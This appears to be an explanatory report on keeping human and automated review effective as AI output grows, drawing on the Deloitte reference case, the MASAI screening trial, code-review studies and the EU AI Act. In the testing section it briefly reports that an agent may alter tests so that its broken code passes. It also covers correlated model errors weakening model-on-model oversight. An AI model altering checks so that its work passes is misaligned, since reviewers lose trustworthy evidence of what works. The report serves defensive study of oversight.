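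Checking the references would have cost little. If the report had 150 references and each took five minutes, checking them would have taken 12.5 hours. At A$300 an hour, that is A$3,750, less than 1% of the contract. Counting only the refund, the check was worth making if skipping it carried more than about a 4% chance of having to pay one. Deloitte may have thought the chance was lower, but it is more likely that nobody compared the cost with the risk and each person assumed a colleague had checked.

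The department's spokesman said that the substance of the review stood despite the inventions and that no recommendation had changed. A critic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody can trust recommendations that rest on a flawed and originally undisclosed method. A conclusion can be right even if a reference is false, and some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits. But the department had paid for a reason to believe the conclusion. If nobody opened these references, the department can't tell from the report which other claims anybody verified.

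References are also the part of a report that an outsider can check. Rudge could discover that an article didn't exist without access to the department's computers, but a mistaken account of how the system calculates a penalty could have gone unnoticed. Most consulting reports never become public, so even their references may go unread by anyone with a reason to doubt them. We can't tell from one published case how often this happens, and the lack of others is weak evidence that it is rare.

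### Medicine: less reading, inside a trial

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists are in short supply, and the great majority of scans show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which scans need a second reader.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the scores. For scans scoring 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the images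 without the marks.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

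| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no clear rise in false alarms. The trial didn't measure reading time, but at the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists would have saved nearly 1,000 hours.

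The interval cancers are the closest thing to escaped errors, although not all of them are mistakes. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan. Before the trial, the researchers decided that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method therefore passed narrowly, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, so Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", overstates the result.

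This limit made the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness explicit. In a group of this size, a 20% increase would have meant about 19 more interval cancers in exchange for those 1,000 hours. People can reasonably disagree about whether that worst case is acceptable, but they can't debate a trade-off that a reviewer makes by skimming without telling anyone. The researchers also set a level of cancer detection, 3 per 1,000 women, at which they could stop the trial early.

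#### Why fewer readings did no visible harm

The risk scores separated the scans well. Among the first 80,000 women, the scans that scored 10 made up 7% of the AI group and contained 85% of the cancers found. The 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7 contained six of those cancers. Earlier research suggests that a second reader finds an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 9% more at Swedish detection rates. If that share were the same at every score, a second reader would need more than 1,100 hours to find each extra cancer in the low-scoring scans, compared with about three hours in the scans that scored 10. Deming's inspection rule supports checking some kinds of item and not others when they can be separated this way.

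The small number of cancers found in the low-scoring group doesn't by itself prove that the scores are accurate, because radiologists who know that a scan has a low score may look less carefully and find fewer cancers. Counting interval cancers was the way to check, because a cancer that both the system and the radiologist miss usually turns up later.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed readers the scores. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones, where one scan in 14 contained a cancer. The trial thus made deliberate use of the rarity effect seen in the luggage experiments, but this risked making readers even less alert to cancers in low-scoring scans.

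The result doesn't show that one reader is as good as two. The AI group had fewer readers, but those readers also had scores and marks to help them, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two changes. The marks may have helped readers find enough extra cancers to make up for those a second reader would have caught.

It also doesn't show that people can safely halve their review of AI-written documents. The radiologist still looked at every scan and, as with the AI-drafted CT reports, had the evidence in front of her, whereas a reader of the Deloitte report had to find it.

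The trial also took place at one centre, with one type of scanner, one version of the AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that it did not measure overdiagnosis (the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. He also cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study compared results over time without a control group, so other changes could explain the drop, but such a loss of skill would be slow to appear in a screening programme.

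Many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported reading, according to Lund University. These regions won't have a randomly chosen group with two readers for comparison. Lång and colleagues warned in 2023 that good results could make radiologists rely on the system too much over time, and that hospitals would need to monitor its performance. They planned to keep the trial's mammograms to test new versions of the software on cases with known outcomes.

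### Cost, feedback and who pays

| | Cost of checking | When a missed fault comes to light | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | High, because someone has to compare two languages | Often never, if the client reads only one of them | The client and its readers |
| Law | Minutes for an invented case, longer for a misrepresented one | Weeks or months, when an opponent or a judge looks | The opponent, the court and the lawyer's client, and sometimes the lawyer |
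| Consulting | Low for references, high for the analysis | When an outsider happens to look, if anyone does | The client and the people its policy affects |
| Breast screening | About a minute per scan, for every woman screened | Up to two years or so | The patient |

The time a check takes explains less than one might expect about whether people do it. Of the four fields, law has some of the quickest checks and the most public record of people skipping them. Individual mammograms are also quick to read, but radiologists read every one, even though at the trial's detection rates they screen more than 150 women to find one cancer.

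Fast feedback doesn't explain the difference either. A lawyer may hear of an invented case within weeks, while the Swedish researchers waited two years for their answer, but the lawyer hears only about the fakes that someone else caught. Sweden's cancer registry also records the cancers of women whose scans looked clear, so researchers can estimate what share of cancers the readers found. That share is close to *d*, which neither Monperrus nor his critics could supply for code review. It was 74% for standard double reading. Before anyone changed the procedure, people might have expected two specialists per scan to find a much larger share.

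In all four fields, much of the loss from missed errors falls on someone other than the person who saves time by checking less. In breast screening it falls on the patient, who, like a translation buyer, can't judge the work herself. She depends on researchers and health authorities to count the cancers that readers miss. In a few days, a law firm could estimate how often it misses invented citations by looking up every case cited in a random sample of its past filings. For a similar estimate, a translation agency would have to pay a second translator to compare each sampled text with its original, and its usual rates may not cover such a thorough check.

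## Which measures keep checking effective at higher volume?

Firms can check more work without lowering the quality of review if they make each check quicker, have an automated reviewer read the work first, and save people's time for the work that could do the most damage. The evidence for some of these measures is fairly good. But each takes effort, so a manager under pressure can cut it as easily as review itself, and firms also need a way to notice when that happens.

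### Making each check cheaper

Small changes are easier to review than large ones, but splitting a large change afterwards can be hard. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a pull request at Google that was too big for any one reviewer to grasp. Her team tried to split it, but the parts depended on one another, and some were approved while others waited for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week the main version of the program was broken. Osmani recommends telling coding agents to make small changes from the start. A reviewer can then return one faulty piece without holding up the rest, although the total reading time stays the same. At 200 lines an hour, 1,000 lines take five hours to read whether they arrive in one piece or in ten.

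Automated tests take little effort to run, but somebody has to decide what result counts as correct. An AI system that has just written a refund function that ignores vouchers may then write a test that passes only if vouchers are ignored. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty AI-written programs. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote independently of it. Writing the tests first takes no extra effort. The independent tests still missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to expose.

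Firms often judge tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Coverage doesn't measure whether the tests check for the right results. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 AI-written tests and found 623 that checked for the wrong result, a mistake that coverage tools can't detect. Tests may therefore meet a manager's demand for 90% coverage while checking very little. Osmani advises reviewers to read changes to the tests more carefully than the code, because an agent that breaks something may change the test so that the broken code passes.

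A formal proof goes further than a test because it shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Software checks the proof, so a person has to read only the specification. In a post, Vaughan (2026) reports that one AI system produced code and proofs that passed this check on 92.7% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, but he adds that the programming language is impractical for most everyday work. A proof also can't reveal that the specification is missing a requirement.

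Traceable sources help in a similar way in reports and legal filings. Software can check whether a cited case exists and whether the quoted words appear in it. Those two kinds of error made up about 73% of the errors in LawDistrict's analysis of court filings. A lawyer reviewing a brief could then spend her time looking for real cases that it misrepresents, which take the most reading to find. But a page full of working links may look so well checked that she doesn't open any of them.

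### Automated reviewers

AI systems can now find a large share of known faults in code for a few dollars per change. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,000 past pull requests from open-source projects, each with a fault that people had later confirmed. Reviewers had commented on half of the faults before the merge, and people reported the other half afterwards. Nobody told the agents that the changes contained faults. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the fault in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. A review cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes.

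Human reviewers had caught 50% of these faults, but that figure reflects how Yang and colleagues assembled the test. The agent found 79.6% of the faults that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. People had therefore caught about 36% of the faults that the agent missed, a kind of figure that the argument over Monperrus's proposal lacked.

Suppose again that 5% of changes are faulty and a human review takes an hour. After the agent's review and the resulting fixes, about 1.4% of changes are still faulty. If a person finds 36% of those, the hour is worthwhile only when an escaped error takes more than about 200 hours to repair. This supports Monperrus on routine changes, but also keeping human review where a fault could be very expensive. The estimate is rough because it depends on the even split between the two kinds of fault, and because the test can't include faults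 that nobody noticed.

The agents also did worse on code from a large company, by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the faults there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. To find the others, a reviewer had to know something about the rest of the program or run it, but the agents spent only 8% of their steps running code. They opened the right file 96% of the time but identified the fault in 56% of cases. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because it was described as working in both a code comment and the description of the change. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents should review without human supervision only when a change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm.

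In the same study, people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and agents were better at spotting severe bugs. Programmers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) hoped that automated review would deal with small faults and free them to think about larger questions. That presumably depends on whether their managers let them use the saved time this way.

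#### What developers report about their own tools

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says the company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its review tool's findings as incorrect. The tool comments on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50 lines. After Anthropic adopted the tool, which doesn't approve changes by itself, the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to InfoQ (2026). *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI has a model review all its internal pull requests and that more than 80% of its developers' reactions are positive.

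These figures count a comment as wrong only when an engineer marks it as incorrect, so they miss wrong comments that engineers ignore. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Of the conversations started by AI agents, 85–87% ended after the first comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by agents, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people.

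A suggestion can be useful even if nobody adopts it. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 rejected suggestions that someone had answered. About 29% were wrong and 16% unnecessary, but for 24% the developer had fixed the problem another way. The true error rate for such tools is therefore probably well above 1% and well below the 83% one might infer from the adoption figures. Even so, the projects received about 73,000 suggestions they didn't use, which would have taken more than 1,200 hours to review at a minute each.

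Automated comments can also hinder human reviewers. In an experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that people who started from an automated review found more minor faults than people who worked alone, but did not find a greater number of serious ones or save any time. The tools have improved since. In a randomised trial, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found that reviews took 5.5% longer when reviewers could see AI-written fixes, because they felt obliged to check them. Hiding the fixes until a reviewer chose to open them removed the delay.

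Making the automated reviewer more thorough also has drawbacks. Yang and colleagues improved detection by up to 5.8% by asking for more comprehensive comments, which raised the cost by only about 10%. But their test counted known faults and ignored false alarms, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate instructions can make models report faults in correct code. A programmer quoted in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said that people who get too many false alarms start to ignore the feedback and miss the real problems.

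Firms can also scale back automated review. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one cheaper model found about 36% of the faults at its lowest effort setting and 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much. According to Anthropic's documentation, a firm can set Anthropic's tool to review a pull request after every update, once, or only on request, and the first option costs the most. A firm that switches to a cheaper setting can still report that AI reviewed every change.

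### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

An automated reviewer adds little if it misunderstands the task in the same way as the AI that did the work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they come from the same developer, and when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but be less useful for checking one another's work.

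Adding more models doesn't necessarily make checking more reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which model was right.

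Some models are bad at catching their own errors. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models modernise old code and then check whether the new version behaved the same way. In 262 cases it did not, and the models approved 83 of these. Five of the models caught nearly all their own errors, while another five missed between 20% and 100%. How many errors a model made didn't predict how many it would catch, so a firm has to measure the two separately. Self-review is common. Zhong and colleagues found that when an agent reviewed AI-written code, it was reviewing its own work 94% of the time.

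Adding a review by a different model can catch more errors if that model is good enough. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from using two different models. The study is a single-author preprint, and Song couldn't verify some of the records.

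*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that review by a second model can also make code worse. On 116 programming problems, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7% after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed and rewrote its solutions. When GPT-5.5 reviewed and rewrote Claude's solutions, the success rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 fixed three solutions and broke 13. Neither reviewer could run the code. It seems safer to let an automated reviewer point out problems without changing the work, or at least to rerun the tests after it makes changes.

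### Sorting work by risk

Many practitioners would review risky changes closely and let routine ones through with automated checks alone. Osmani would give a settings change a quick look, but would require a change to payment code to pass tests, reviews by two different AI tools, a security check and a review by a person who knows the system. Danjou, in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, would automatically merge routine updates to third-party software components once they pass the tests. His company sells tools for merging code, so it benefits if firms agree with him.

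The people who repair failures are better placed to decide what counts as risky than the person who wants a change released, who has a reason to call it routine. They know better which parts of the program do damage when they break, and they can write rules that software applies automatically. The online shop might require full review of anything that touches payments or customers' addresses. A change's size is a poor substitute for such rules. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but its tool flagged it. Osmani mentions a study of 33,707 pull requests by agents that predicted from size and file types how much reviewing each would need, which isn't the same as how much harm it could do.

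Any set of rules will put some changes in the wrong tier. A change to how the shop calculates dates doesn't touch payments or addresses, but it could break refunds. The shop can find such cases by checking which tier each error that review missed came from, as the Swedish screening researchers did when they counted cancers that appeared after a clear scan. It can also fully review a random sample of the changes it classed as routine.

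Such a sample takes little reviewer time but can take months to reveal a problem. If the shop makes 800 routine changes a month and fully reviews one in 20, it spends 20 hours on 40 reviews. If 2% of the routine changes are actually dangerous, a month's sample has a 45% chance of containing none of them. It takes nearly four months to be 95% sure of sampling one. Meanwhile, the shop can watch the share of changes in each tier. If the routine share grows from 60% to 80% while the work stays the same, people are probably relabelling changes to save time.

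### Sampling that tightens itself

In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for factory inspection that increases checking when faults appear, whereas an ordinary sample stays the same size when the work gets worse. The inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are faultless, then checks only a random fraction *f*. As soon as she finds a fault, she goes back to checking every item until *i* in a row are again faultless.

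If *p* is the fault rate, the share of items she checks in the long run is

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*)ⁱ).

With *i* = 100, *f* = 10% and a fault rate of 1%, a period of full checking lasts 173 items on average, and a period of sampling lasts 1,000 items, of which she checks 100. She therefore checks 273 items out of every 1,173, or 23%. At a fault rate of 5%, full checking lasts about 3,360 items and sampling only 200, so she checks 95%. The level of checking rises with the fault rate, without anyone having to know that rate beforehand or decide to check more.

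The formula assumes that the inspector finds every fault in the items she checks. The right side of the table shows the results if she finds only half of those faults. On both sides, someone corrects the faults she finds.

| Fault rate | Share checked, all faults found | Items still faulty | Share checked, half of faults found | Items still faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 0.8% | 15% | 0.9% |
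| 2% | 46% | 1.1% | 23% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.3% | 58% | 3.5% |

With perfect inspection, the share of items still faulty never averages more than about 1.1%, whatever the fault rate. That limit no longer holds when the inspector misses half of the faults. At a fault rate of 5%, about 14 times as many faulty items then get through as with perfect inspection, because she misses faults in the items she checks and also returns to sampling too soon. This is a serious weakness for AI output, because an approval without comment counts as a pass, so a reviewer who skims and finds nothing is allowed to check less.

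Dodge's formula also assumes that faults occur independently, whereas AI systems tend to repeat theirs. Suppose a new model version raises the fault rate from 1% to 5% while the team is sampling. On average, 200 items go by before the team finds a fault in its sample, and nine other faulty items have already passed. If all ten faults come from the same misunderstanding, the team can search the earlier items for it, which is quicker than reviewing them from scratch. Returning to full checking whenever the model changes, without waiting for a fault, would be safer still.

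### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Planting known errors is the most direct way to learn whether reviewers are still paying attention. Airport X-ray machines already do this by occasionally adding a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag, then displaying a message that it was a test. The airport learns what share of these fake weapons each screener finds, and the screener sees weapons more often, which counters the tendency to miss rare targets.

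Suppose the online shop plants 40 faults in a month and its reviewers find 28, or 70%. If they also find 14 others that are real, there were probably about 20 real faults, so about six escaped. This estimate is imprecise because, with only 40 planted faults, the true detection rate could easily be between 55% and 82%. The test can therefore reveal a drop in the detection rate from 70% to a third, but not a drop to 60%. If writing and later removing each fault takes 15 minutes, the month's test takes ten hours, plus the time reviewers spend on the planted faults.

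The planted faults have to be about as hard to find as real ones, or the test will overstate how well reviewers perform. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) has good examples for written work. To test AI reviewers of research papers, it changed a reported 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5 in one place only, or reversed a conclusion while leaving the supporting statements intact. A firm could give the same planted faults to its automated tools and its staff, then count how many of the faults missed by the tools were caught by the staff. It would not have to rely on a benchmark built from other people's code.

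Planting errors to test reviewers is easy to get wrong. Someone has to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer. If managers punish low scores, reviewers will warn each other about the planted errors. The practice also produces nothing a customer can use, so teams are tempted to drop it when they are busy, which is when the results would be most informative.

### Limits on output

None of these measures is enough if people can submit unlimited work. The simplest remedy is to accept only as much as the reviewers can handle, which was ten requests a day at the online shop. If four fifths of the requests are routine and need only three minutes each, the limit rises to 35. A programmer who reaches the limit can review a colleague's work or improve the tests until there is room again.

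Under Dodge's plan, the limit has to change with the fault rate. At a fault rate of 1%, the reviewers examine 23% of the requests, so they can handle about 43 a day. At 5%, they examine 95% and can handle only ten. A shop used to 43 would have to slow down sharply or abandon the plan when its AI system got worse. Danjou, who runs up to seven AI sessions at once, similarly says that he gets only as much work from them as he can review and merge, however much they could produce.

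The case for limits rests on arithmetic, because the evidence from firms mainly shows what happens without them. Limits are also the least attractive measure to managers because they visibly reduce the number of merged pull requests. That visibility may be an advantage. When reviewers are too busy, a manager who wants more output has to raise the limit openly, whereas without a limit the reviewers start to skim.

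Teams can also limit when requests arrive. Boonstra describes "approval fatigue", in which a stream of small requests leads people to click "Approve" by reflex. Her team stopped requests from arriving in the evenings and at weekends, but she gives no figures on whether people then read them more carefully.

### Thoroughness before review begins

Some of the reviewer's work is easier for the person who submits the change. Osmani would refuse to review a change unless it comes with a statement of its purpose, the results of its tests and proof that someone ran it. Without these, the reviewer may be "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", as a developer whom Osmani quotes put it. Requiring them is an example of TETO at a handover. The programmer spends ten minutes on something that might take a reviewer half an hour, because she knows what she asked the AI system to do.

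Reviewers should have evidence they can trust without taking the author's word for it. Boonstra's team attaches an AI-written guide to every pull request, describing the change, what it might break and how risky it is. The guide can direct reviewers to the right place, but a reviewer who reads it instead of the code is trading thoroughness for efficiency. This kind of description fooled Yang and colleagues' agents. A test log produced by the firm's own system is less likely to be wrong than a paragraph saying that the tests passed.

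### Legal minimums

The law can set a minimum level of oversight that managers may not cut. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

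These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They won't cover most of the AI-written code, reports and translations that firms review.

Because Article 14 isn't in force, nobody can yet measure whether it leads to careful oversight or becomes a formality. The many silent approvals at the firm that doubled its output suggest that formality is a real risk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from people running fleets of agents. For contributors who used AI more sparingly, the gap disappeared when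 the comparison gave prolific contributors less weight.

Required oversight can also work, as it did with the physicians who verified every AI-drafted report. They had few reports and enough time to check them, conditions that a law about the design of AI systems can't guarantee. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time per decision or share of errors they must catch. An inspector could learn much more by asking how many planted errors the overseers found last month than by reading a log of their approvals.
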